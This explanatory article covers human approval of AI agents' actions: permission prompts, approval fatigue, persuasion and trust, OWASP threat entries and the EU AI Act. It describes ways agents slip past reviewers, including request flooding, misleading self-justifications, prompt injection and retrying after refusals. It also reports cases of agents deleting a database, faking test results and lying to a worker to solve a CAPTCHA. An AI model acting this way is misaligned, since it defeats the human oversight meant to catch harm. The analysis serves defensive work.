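# Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions: Fatigue, Persuasion and Misplaced Trust

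## How a person comes to approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) to plan steps and carry them out through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. A chatbot's bad answer does little damage until somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete files or send money itself. Many developers therefore make the software pause before an action, show it to a person, and proceed only if the person agrees. Engineers call this having a human in the loop.

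Human approval of an agent's actions is common but mostly optional. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool's use. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The protocol also lets each product's developers choose the form of the check. In any form, the check's value depends on the person's attention, because someone who approves without looking gives the agent as much freedom as it would have with no check, while leaving a record that a human consented.

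### One request from start to finish

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because Anthropic documents its permission prompts in detail. Suppose a developer asks it to repair a function that miscounts dates. The model generates a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command or sending an email. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next call. The first few calls will probably search and read the project's files. Claude Code doesn't ask the developer to approve most of these, because it runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking.

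Suppose the developer then approves an edit to the function, and the model generates a call to run the project's tests. According to Anthropic, before the call runs, it first goes through any hooks, which are small checking programs the user has installed. Claude Code then checks the call against a set of rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user, and an allow rule, which is a user's standing permission for a type of tool call, lets it run without a prompt. Claude Code evaluates the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

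In this case no rule matches, and the session is in Manual mode, where a person reviews most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The software stops and displays an approval prompt, a message that holds a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. In Anthropic's documented example the prompt has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can pick one of four answers:

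- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, where a permission classifier (an automated checker that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person) takes over the reviewing;
- no.

The command does not run until the developer responds. According to Anthropic, applications that other companies build on its toolkit can wait indefinitely for a response and can also let the user change the call before it runs. If the developer says yes in Claude Code, the command runs and its output goes to the model. A plain no ends the agent's turn, while a no with a typed reason goes back to the model, which looks for another way. The developer can also attach a comment to a yes, but Claude Code delivers it to the model only after the command has run, so a developer who types "fine, as long as this uses the test database" has approved the command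 whichever database it uses.

The "don't ask again" answer lasts longest. Claude Code saves it as an allow rule for later sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's folder together with its history), so an approval given while fixing a date function still applies weeks later, during another task. To limit the danger, Anthropic offers this answer only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Other products have similar options. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that "Allow Once" is the default for terminal commands in the code editor VS Code, and that permanently approving a command prefix approves it with any arguments. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands based on their opening words, and it applies the strictest rule that matches.

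Products differ in when they ask for approval. OpenAI's Codex starts inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but requests approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. It also always asks before calling an outside tool if the call is labeled "destructive", so whether the user is asked depends partly on whether the tool's maker applied that label.

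Human review is no longer the default for every agent. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a classifier would become the default reviewer on its main paid plans. VS Code and Codex still send requests to the user unless the user or an organisation changes the setting. Even in auto mode, the user still answers any prompt that an ask rule forces.

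In Claude Code, the software rather than the model enforces the permission rules, so nothing the model writes can lift a deny rule. But the model's text may well persuade the developer to approve an action, and the software accepts that approval. This makes the developer an attractive target.

### What the reviewer sees, and what stays out of view

The prompt for `npm test` shows the command that will run and a description that the model generated alongside it. Nothing on the screen guarantees that the two agree.

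Even the command may not show the developer what code will run. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project's own files define. A developer who knows the project can probably guess what that is, but the prompt looks the same if an earlier edit changed the script. Anthropic is wary of saved permissions for commands like this. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops allow rules for package managers' run commands and for general script interpreters, because such rules let arbitrary code run.

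When an agent proposes an edit to a file, the reviewer usually sees a diff, which shows the lines the edit would remove and add. A diff is about as complete as an approval prompt can be, because it shows the change itself. The reviewer still has to read it carefully and work out how the changed lines will behave with the rest of the program.

At the other extreme, a person approves a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model explores the project and writes a proposal in prose for the developer to approve. One approval option also switches to auto mode, so a single decision can cover dozens of tool calls that had not been written when the developer approved the plan.

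VS Code displays tool calls in a confirmation dialog. Microsoft urges users to read the tool's name and input parameters before they approve, but according to its *Use tools with agents*, they have to expand the dialog to see the parameters. A hurried user can approve without doing so. Terminal confirmations in VS Code are read-only, so a user who wants a slightly different command has to reject the call and tell the agent what to change.

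The approval prompt usually leaves out several things, including the material the agent read before proposing the action. A web page, email or code comment can contain hidden instructions that the agent then follows, which is called an indirect prompt injection. The reviewer sees the resulting command but would have to search the session's history to find the passage behind it. Partly for this reason, VS Code lets users review a tool's result before it enters the agent's context, though this gives them more to read.

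A request may also leave out the action's consequences. A request to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a shared project) may not show that a colleague is using it. In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt for that deletion would contain the job's name, but only someone who knew whose job it was could tell that anything was wrong.

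The reviewer may not know which agent made a request. Agents can hand parts of a task to other agents. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a nested agent's approval request appears in the main run, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. The user may then be judging an action by an agent whose instructions they didn't write.

### Three ways the check fails

Anthropic attributes dangerous actions to four causes. An overeager agent may go beyond what the user authorised in order to finish the job. An agent may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. An attacker may plant instructions that redirect the agent. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time. An attacker can also tamper with an agent in other ways, such as through the tools it relies on. A compromised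 agent is one whose behaviour an attacker has altered without the user's knowledge.

The person asked to approve the action is supposed to stop it in all of these cases. Three main things can prevent this, even without an attacker: too many requests, a persuasive but misleading account of the action, and trust that makes checking seem unnecessary. The security project OWASP lists each of these as a threat.

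Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval prompts accumulate. Prompts can accumulate without any ill intent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's earlier default was to request approval for every file write and shell command, so a conscientious developer on a long task spent much of it approving harmless actions. A misbehaving agent can add prompts by answering each refusal with a variation on the same action. OpenAI gives a reason to expect this behaviour. Developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. Both companies limit this persistence when an automated reviewer issues the refusals. Codex aborts the turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Claude Code stops after three in a row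 or 20 in total and turns to the person. An attacker who controls an agent can also flood the reviewer with prompts deliberately, so that the harmful request arrives when the reviewer has stopped reading.

An agent's explanation can mislead even a reviewer who reads it. Anthropic gives the examples of an agent claiming that an action is safe because "the user implicitly approved it earlier", or that the thing it is about to delete is "definitely agent-owned". For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its classifier receives, so that the classifier judges the action alone. A human reviewer still sees the agent's explanation, and often reads it first because it is shorter and easier than the command. The explanation can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. If the model has wrongly concluded that a shared database is a private test copy, the command and the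 explanation will both reflect that error, and a developer who checks one against the other will find that they match. If an attacker has planted an instruction for the agent, the attacker may have shaped the explanation as well as the command.

Trust is harder to criticise, because a reviewer often has good grounds for it. After 200 sensible commands, a developer who expects the next one to be sensible will nearly always be right. But a good record on routine work is weak evidence of how the agent will act when it comes across a malicious web page or a credential that belongs to another task. If an agent is compromised halfway through a session, the reviewer still trusts it because of its earlier work. An overeager agent is also easy to trust, because its actions, as Anthropic describes them, look like reasonable problem-solving that has gone beyond what the user wanted.

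A user may also approve an action because they assume that a sandbox, a filter or the absence of a warning means that something has already checked it. This assumption can reflect automation bias, the tendency to rely on what an automated system reports or fails to report instead of checking for oneself. Microsoft warns that VS Code's automatic approval of terminal commands is a convenience and not a security boundary, because disguised commands can escape its rules.

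Fatigue, persuasion and misplaced trust will often occur together. Tiredness and trust in the agent both make a reviewer more likely to accept the agent's description of an action.

### Measuring a reviewer

Three rates together show how well a reviewer, human or automated, is doing. The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer blocks. The false alarm rate is the share of safe requests that the reviewer blocks. The figures below are invented and describe a reviewer who handles 1,000 requests.

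| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The catch rate is 15 in 20, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Engineers who test classifiers often report the false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that get through (25% here). Their false-positive rate is the same as the false alarm rate.

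The two reviewer rates have different denominators, and neither is enough on its own to judge a reviewer. A reviewer who blocks everything, for example, has a perfect catch rate but is useless. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide when dangerous requests are rare. The reviewer in the table makes the right decision on 946 of 1,000 requests, while someone who approves every request without reading it is right on 980 and catches nothing.

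The share of requests that a reviewer approves, 93.6% in the table, is also a poor guide to how well they review. A second reviewer who blocked 64 requests at random would have the same approval share but would catch about one dangerous request on average instead of 15. Refusing also doesn't feel very rewarding to the reviewer who does it well, because only 15 of the 64 refusals, a little under a quarter, stopped anything dangerous.

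Filling in such a table for real requests is hard because somebody has to decide which ones were dangerous. A command that one user wants can be a disaster for another. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Refusals are ambiguous too. If a developer turns down a harmless command because they would rather do the job another way, these definitions count the refusal as a false alarm, even though the developer made no mistake.

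## What OWASP and the EU AI Act say about human approvers

Security specialists began listing the ways an approver can fail before researchers had many counts of such failures with AI agents. One influential list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation whose Top 10 of web application risks is a common reference for developers. Its GenAI Security Project extends that work to generative AI, with contributors from software companies, banks and security vendors. OWASP's guidance is not binding, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who lead its work on agents, report in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services now reference or embed that work.

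Two OWASP documents deal with human approvers. *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats, T1 to T17, with advice on countering each; the current version, 1.1, dates from December 2025. The shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out the same month and has its own numbering, ASI01 to ASI10.

### T10: too much to review

T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, is OWASP's closest match to approval fatigue. OWASP defines it as an attack that exploits a system's dependence on human oversight by overloading people with requests and difficult decisions until they approve hastily and scrutinize less. OWASP also notes that a group of agents can generate decisions faster than people can consider them. This can happen without an attacker, and the ordinary prompts of a long coding session fit that part of the description well. A team that took the definition literally might watch for attacks and overlook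 fatigue from routine prompts.

In one of OWASP's three scenarios, "Human Intervention Interface Manipulation", an attacker has tampered with the software between the agent and the reviewer. The reviewer sees a request with an invented context, and the critical details are hard to find. Even a reviewer with one request a day and an hour to study it would make the wrong decision if the screen showed false information, so the defence has to be in the software that draws the screen.

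Under "Cognitive Overload and Decision Bypass", OWASP describes a reviewer who faces too many tasks, artificial deadlines and complicated choices, and starts approving in a hurry. Elsewhere in the catalogue, OWASP applies this to a system that processes employees' expense claims. An attacker uses a prompt injection to trigger thousands of low-priority approval requests, and the reviewers rubber-stamp high-impact fraudulent transactions. In another example, an agent monitors home security cameras, and reviewers get so many false alerts that they struggle to pick out a real threat. OWASP thinks agents may be worse than older alarm systems here, because an agent can escalate false positives by itself.

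The remaining scenario, "Trust Mechanism Subversion", is about too little trust. An attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies into the agent's dealings with people, who lose confidence in it and become unsure how to validate its decisions. The attacker's gain is less obvious here, because a suspicious reviewer has a higher false alarm rate, which delays work but doesn't let a fraudulent payment through. OWASP says that uncertainty makes oversight less effective, but gives little detail on how. A reviewer who keeps refusing harmless requests may come under pressure to keep the work moving, and then approve more freely than before or turn the check off.

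### T15: a user who believes the agent

T15, Human Manipulation, concerns the trust people develop when they talk to an agent directly. OWASP argues that this trust makes them less sceptical, so an attacker who controls the agent can influence their decisions without their noticing. In OWASP's first scenario, an employee uses a business assistant to handle an invoice, but an indirect prompt injection has caused the assistant to replace the supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The answer looks ordinary, and the employee sends the money. In the second, an assistant tells a user to click a link to a security update. The link leads to a phishing site (a fake page that collects login details), and the attacker takes over the account.

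In both scenarios, the person sends the money or opens the link, not the agent. An approval prompt for a tool call might therefore never appear, and the company's records would show an employee making a normal payment. For this reason, OWASP's suggested controls for T15 deal largely with what the agent can tell people. OWASP recommends that developers monitor whether the agent's behaviour fits its role, limit its ability to print links, and filter its responses with guardrails or another model. Limiting links would help against the phishing message. A filter would probably struggle to catch the invoice, because a fraudster's bank account number looks like any other. Comparing the number with the one already on file would be a better check.

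OWASP's catalogue works through three example systems in full, but never lists both overload (T10) and human manipulation (T15) as threats to the same one. It lists manipulation for the office assistant, and overload for the cameras and the expense system. But a real attacker would have good reason to combine the two, since fatigue and persuasion reinforce each other.

### Playbook 5, measure by measure

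The catalogue has six playbooks of advice. Playbook 5 covers both T10 and T15, and its 13 measures are in steps that OWASP labels proactive, reactive and detective.

Seven are proactive. Among them, developers should use a trust score to sort the review queue by risk, and should automate low-risk approvals while keeping people on high-impact tasks. These two measures would help a lot in the expense example, because the thousands of minor requests would never reach a person and the fraudulent transactions would be near the top of a short queue. They would help less with the cameras, where the flood consists of events that look dangerous. Attackers would also have a reason to target the scorer. One detail of OWASP's risk tiers looks doubtful. Its summary of T10 recommends adjusting the level of human oversight according to "risk, confidence, and context", but doesn't specify whose confidence.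 If it is the agent's own, an agent that is confidently wrong will get the least review.

Two more measures limit volume. One caps the notifications that agents generate, and the other sets frequency thresholds for notifications, requests and approvals. OWASP doesn't specify what should happen to a request that exceeds the threshold. If the software lets it through, a flood of requests can bypass the reviewer. If the software refuses it, legitimate work stops, and if the request waits, urgent requests behind it may be delayed. One possible model is the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on repeated refusals by their automated reviewers, which stop the agent or call a person when it keeps trying.

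The playbook also calls for "dual-agent verification" before an AI system can change its own operational goals. No person takes part in this check, so it protects the reviewer only indirectly, by making it harder for someone to turn the agent against the reviewer. Another measure spreads requests across several reviewers according to their workload. That should reduce each reviewer's fatigue, though someone who sees only every fifth request from a session may miss a pattern across the requests. The last proactive measure, giving reviewers AI-assisted explanation summaries, is harder to reconcile with T15 and is discussed below.

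Under the reactive step, "Identify AI-Induced Human Manipulation", developers should check that the agent's goals stay consistent and track how often it tries to change them. Neither measure covers people or what the agent tells them. In the invoice scenario, the assistant's goal may not visibly change, because it still answers a question about a supplier, but with one wrong number. OWASP's Playbook 1, on the agent's reasoning, has a more fitting measure, which is to flag responses that try to manipulate people or influence their decisions in unintended ways. Playbook 5 repeats several of Playbook 1's measures but omits this one.

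The four detective measures OWASP recommends are making logs tamper-proof with cryptography, watching the AI system's decision-making for anomalies in real time, logging human overrides of the agent and studying reviewers' patterns, and flagging suspicious reversals, where someone denies a high-risk output and later approves it. The reversal check is the most useful of the four for spotting a worn-down approver, but it depends on the software recognising the second request as the same action in different words. The override log is harder to interpret, because a low number of overrides, like a high approval share, could come from either a careless reviewer or a careful one. Telling them apart would require knowing the reviewer's catch rate, for instance by slipping in requests already known to be dangerous, and nothing in Playbook 5 tests reviewers this way. None of the 13 measures involves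 confirming an action through a channel that the agent doesn't control.

Other recommendations in the catalogue are each sensible on their own, but together they add to the reviewers' load, which is the problem T10 describes. Playbook 3 requires explicit user approval for tool calls with financial, medical or administrative functions, and human verification before AI-generated code runs with elevated privileges. The entry on deceptive agents recommends human confirmation of high-risk actions. OWASP concedes part of the problem under T5, which covers false information that spreads between agents, by noting that secondary validation will run into the same limits of scale.

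### ASI09 and what the Top 10 left out

The OWASP (2025) Top 10 had more than 100 contributors, and its review board included representatives of the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list's ninth entry is ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) defines it as attackers exploiting over-trust in an agent's outputs "through deception, emotional manipulation, or fake explainability", leading to unsafe or fraudulent approvals. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* uses the same wording.

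Sotiropoulos illustrates the entry with a payment. An assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". Data that an attacker planted in the agent's stored memory has distorted the verification, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. Unlike in T15's invoice scenario, the deception happens at the approval step. The operator could refuse the payment but relies on the agent's own assurance to decide.

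The security vendor behind PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* sets out the common patterns in more detail:

- Insufficient explainability, where the agent's reasoning is so opaque that users have to take its output on trust.
- Missing confirmation for sensitive actions, so that a single prompt leads straight to an irreversible transfer, deletion or change of privileges.
- Emotional manipulation, in which the agent's human-like manner persuades people to reveal secrets or do something unsafe.
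- Fake explainability, meaning plausible reasons that the agent has made up and that hide malicious logic.
- Consent laundering, where someone opens a "read-only" preview to inspect an action, and opening it already has side effects.

Missing confirmation is a gap in the design and doesn't require anyone to be gullible. The preview pattern, by contrast, involves a careful reviewer who misunderstands what the screen does, as in the interface manipulation in T10.

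The security training company SecureFlag recommends multi-step approval for payments, deletions, privilege changes, publishing and access to sensitive data. It advises against treating the model's rationale as a guarantee of safety. It says recommendations should carry verifiable information about where their data came from, and the software should block actions that lack it. In the payment example, this could have shown that the assurance about policy came from a memory entry of unknown origin. SecureFlag also recommends tamper-evident logs of the user's request, the agent's recommendation and the exact action approved. If the recommendation were missing, an investigator would see only that the finance operator had agreed to the payment.

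ASI09 takes over most of T15 and focuses it more sharply on approvals, but much of T10 is missing. None of the ten one-line definitions in Sotiropoulos's slides mentions the volume of requests, and ASI09, which is about over-trust, doesn't cover the loss of trust in T10's third scenario. Flooding is still in version 1.1 of the longer catalogue as T10. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, OWASP synchronised that version with the Top 10 and released the two together.

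Many readers will probably use only the short list. They would learn from ASI09 to add confirmations, but could easily miss the warning that confirmations lose their value as they accumulate. Sotiropoulos is clearly aware of this problem, since his slides list "Scaling Human Oversight" among the novel risks of agents. But he also recommends "per-action approval" as a key mitigation in the same slides, and for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a session, that would create the load that T10 describes.

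### Who writes the explanation?

OWASP's Playbook 5 recommends clear, concise explanations of the AI system's decisions so that reviewers can make "faster, more informed decisions". T15 and ASI09 are about people who come to harm by believing what an agent tells them, so at first sight OWASP is recommending, as a defence, the kind of explanation attackers often use to mislead people.

Approvers still need explanations, and ASI09 also counts opaque reasoning as a weakness. A developer who sees a long command with no context may refuse useful work, or may approve it because understanding it would take ten minutes. But the explanation doesn't have to come from the agent. In the finance example, the agent's reason for the payment is that someone verified the policy requirements. Ordinary software could instead show the operator the amount, the receiving account, whether the company has paid that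 account before, and which record the claim of verification is based on. A false entry in the agent's memory would corrupt the agent's reason but not the payment history, so the operator could still see that the account was new. SecureFlag makes a similar distinction when it recommends simple "system-generated risk summaries" with independent verification steps.

A summary from a second AI model may be more independent of the agent if the second model receives only the proposed action, which is why Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input. If the second model reads the same poisoned memory or web page, it may well repeat the same falsehood while appearing independent. OWASP also suggests that mechanistic explainability, which tries to explain a model's output from its internal computations, could help provide explanations at scale. This would avoid relying on the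 agent's own account. But OWASP names no tool that does this for an approval request, and even a perfect tool would only show why the model generated the payment, while the operator needs to know who owns the account being paid.

Playbook 5 doesn't specify who or what should write the summary. A product team could meet the recommendation by displaying the agent's own rationale, which is what ASI09 warns about. The measure would be much safer if it required the summary to be independent of the agent under review. Even then, a reviewer may read the summary instead of the action, and whether explanations help people notice errors is an empirical question.

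### How much evidence is behind the entries?

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the Top 10 entries "are not theoretical risks". They name an example for six of the ten, such as EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts caused an assistant to leak data. ASI09 is one of the four without a named example. For that entry, they write that confident, polished explanations misled operators into approving harmful actions, but they don't identify an operator, a company or a date.

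The longer catalogue has the same gap. All the scenarios under T10 and T15 are generic, and OWASP itself calls the camera example hypothetical. OWASP does describe two real cases under supply chain attacks, a malicious update to Amazon's coding agent and a Replit coding agent that deleted a database and then produced false test results. The nearest thing to a documented case of human manipulation is under T7, on deceptive behaviour, where an agent got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out) by falsely claiming a vision impairment. The worker believed a false explanation from an agent, which is relevant to T15, but wasn't reviewing the agent's actions.

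Retellings of OWASP's entries can make the evidence look firmer than it is. PointGuard AI lists "invoice copilot fraud" among the "incidents" that illustrate ASI09 "in production", but the invoice fraud in OWASP's catalogue is a scenario with no victim or date. Snyk, a security company, teaches the entry through a story about a security engineer who at first checks her agent's summaries against the raw logs. Such stories are fine for training, but they can't show how often real engineers stop checking.

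The entries record the judgement of many people who build and defend these systems, and the mechanisms are believable. Snyk points to experiments in which operators skipped manual checks because an automated system had reported that all was well. The entries work well as a list of things to look for, but they give no catch rates, don't estimate how common the attacks are, and don't show that the 13 measures in Playbook 5 work. In February 2026, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) still described people's susceptibility to compromised agents as previously unexplored. A smaller worry is that some contributors work for companies that sell protection for agents, though OWASP states that its sponsors get no special say.

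The lack of named victims is also only weak evidence that the attacks are rare. When someone approves a fraudulent payment because an agent misled them, the company's log shows a valid approval by an authorised employee, and an investigator may blame the employee's carelessness.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that employers use to screen job applicants or that banks use to judge creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it acts by itself.

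Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight while in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must also enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias". Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

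Unlike OWASP's T10 and ASI09, Article 14 doesn't presuppose an attacker. It also covers overreliance on an honest system that is usually right, which the OWASP entries mostly pass over. But awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve the 200th request without reading it. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't expressly require anyone to measure one. The word "effectively" may prove more demanding, because a regulator could argue that an approval step people routinely click through isn't effective oversight. How regulators and courts will read the word is still unclear.

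These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

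The invented reviewer from the earlier table, who had a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%, can illustrate what a second person might add. Suppose two such reviewers judge every request, their errors are independent, and either can block a request. A dangerous request gets through only if both miss it, which happens with a probability of 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, so the pair catches about 94%. The false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10%, and the number of reviews doubles from 1,000 to 2,000.

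The benefit of a second approver depends on how independent the two approvers are. Two finance operators who read the same false assurance from the same agent would probably make the same mistake, and each may look less closely because the other is looking too. The article's requirement that the two people verify the result "separately" partly addresses this, but it would help more if each also had a separate source of information.

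## Why more requests can mean less protection: a worked model

The calculation for two approvers assumed that each would catch 75% of dangerous requests, no matter how many requests they had to judge. That assumption is convenient but probably wrong.

Suppose a reviewer receives N requests an hour. A share p of them is dangerous (the base rate), the reviewer catches a share c of the dangerous ones, and each dangerous action that gets through costs L. The expected loss per hour is

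N × p × (1 − c) × L

If c never changed, extra harmless requests would waste the reviewer's time without reducing safety. But c depends on N. A person who spends the whole hour reviewing has 90 seconds for each of 40 requests, and only 15 for each of 240.

How much this matters depends on how quickly people notice danger. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, offers a simple curve that Koopman worked out in the 1940s, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to people who check an AI system's work. If a reviewer who hasn't yet found the problem is equally likely to find it in each further second, the chance of finding it within t seconds is

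1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a danger that is there. The table below uses this curve as the catch rate. All its inputs are illustrative: κ is 30 seconds, one dangerous action costs 100 hours of repair work, and the base rate at 40 requests an hour is 0.1%. The last two columns give the expected loss, in hours of repair work, for each hour of reviewing.

| Requests per hour | Seconds for each | Catch rate | Loss if the base rate stays at 0.1% | Loss if all the extra requests are harmless |
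|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 95% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 45 | 78% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 30 | 63% | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 240 | 15 | 39% | 14.6 | 2.4 |

In the fourth column the agent does more of the same work, so dangerous requests increase along with the total. Requests rise sixfold and the loss rises about 73-fold. In the last column only harmless requests are added, and one dangerous request arrives every 25 hours in every row, but the loss still rises twelvefold. Without review the loss there would be 4 hours, so the reviewer prevents 95% of the harm at 40 requests an hour and 39% at 240.

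The size of these effects depends on the curve. The loss still rises on any curve where less time means fewer catches. It would rise much less for dangers a developer can recognise at a glance.

Fifteen seconds is also an upper limit, because most people who approve an agent's actions have other work to do. The agent may be waiting too. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who check AI output, includes a "congestion cost" because each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, applies standard queueing formulas to human approval requests and finds that waiting times rise more than proportionally as reviewers approach full capacity. A reviewer is therefore likely to feel pressure to hurry well before the hour is full.

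The calculation is the same whether the extra requests are routine prompts or a deliberate flood. But an attacker can time the harmful request, whereas an honest agent's mistakes occur at random.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires with each review. An automated guard scored 125 coding-agent actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer, who made no mistakes on the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each one after that, down to a floor of 20%. When the guard sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones did. It also took about twice as large a flood of actions before the reviewer began to approve the harmful request when the guard sent 26% of routine actions rather than 88%.

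Turan says these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which still has to be tested in a study of real reviewers. Turan also labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary work, where nearly every request is safe. The simulation does show that sending more actions to a person can be worse overall, even after counting the dangerous ones that the guard lets through.

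### How a sensible reviewer responds to rare danger

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer who sees mostly harmless requests has a reason to allow more of the doubtful ones. Signal detection theory, which covers decisions based on unclear evidence, explains why. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives medical tests and criminal verdicts as examples of such decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

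In this model, each request has a position on a scale of how dangerous it looks. Dangerous requests tend to fall higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap, because a command that deletes a folder may be a routine clean-up or a disaster. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. It is the distance between their averages, in units of their spread. The reviewer blocks requests that fall above a point on the scale called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more safe ones. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues explain in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (2015) that no threshold avoids this trade-off while the groups overlap.

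The best threshold is the one with the highest expected value. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, gives the formula for it and credits Tanner and Swets, two early developers of the theory:

β = (1 − p)/p × (j − a)/(h − m)

The reviewer should block a request when its appearance is at least β (beta) times as likely for a dangerous request as for a safe one, where β = (1 − p)/p × (j − a)/(h − m). The first fraction is the odds that a request is safe, which are 999 to 1 when p is 0.001. In the second, j and a are the values of allowing and blocking a safe request, so j − a is the value lost in a false alarm. The values of blocking and allowing a dangerous request are h and m, so h − m is the value lost in a miss. On the scale, the threshold lies ln β / d′ above the midpoint between the two averages, where ln is the natural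 logarithm.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a false alarm wastes 12 minutes and a miss wastes 100 hours, or 500 times as much. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, β is 999/500, or about 2. If additional harmless requests lower the base rate to 1 in 6,000, β rises to about 12. The reviewer should then require evidence six times as strong before blocking anything, although each dangerous action would do as much damage as before.

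The next table shows the effect on the catch rate, assuming bell-shaped groups of equal width and a reviewer who always uses the best threshold. The two sensitivities are invented, and the lower one represents a reviewer with less time to read.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Base rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1 in 6,000 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 11.3% |
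| 1.5 | 1 in 6,000 | 18% | 0.8% |

A flood of harmless requests probably both makes dangerous ones a smaller share of the total and leaves less time to review each request. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists insufficient presentation time among the factors that impair detection. Either change alone leaves this reviewer catching most dangers, but together they cut the catch rate to 18%. The reviewer in the last row allows nearly everything because that is the best policy given what they can see and the consequences of mistakes, not because they are lazy.

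Real people don't follow the formula this closely. Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments are slow to adapt their thresholds to the stakes. It takes experiments to find out whether people miss rare targets as often as the theory predicts.

Lijo applies the same kind of reasoning to how long a reviewer should look. Looking takes time, so below some base rate of dangerous requests it isn't worth starting. If blocking a request loses almost nothing, that cut-off is κ divided by the loss from an accident. With the earlier numbers, it is 30 seconds divided by 100 hours, or 1 in 12,000. Above the cut-off, the best reading time grows with the logarithm of the base rate, from about 21 seconds when 1 request in 6,000 is dangerous to about 75 seconds when 1 in 1,000 is. If an accident lost only 10 hours, a reviewer facing 1 dangerous request in 1,000 should read for five or six seconds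 and would catch 17% of the dangers. So a low catch rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, though it may well reflect carelessness where the stakes are high.

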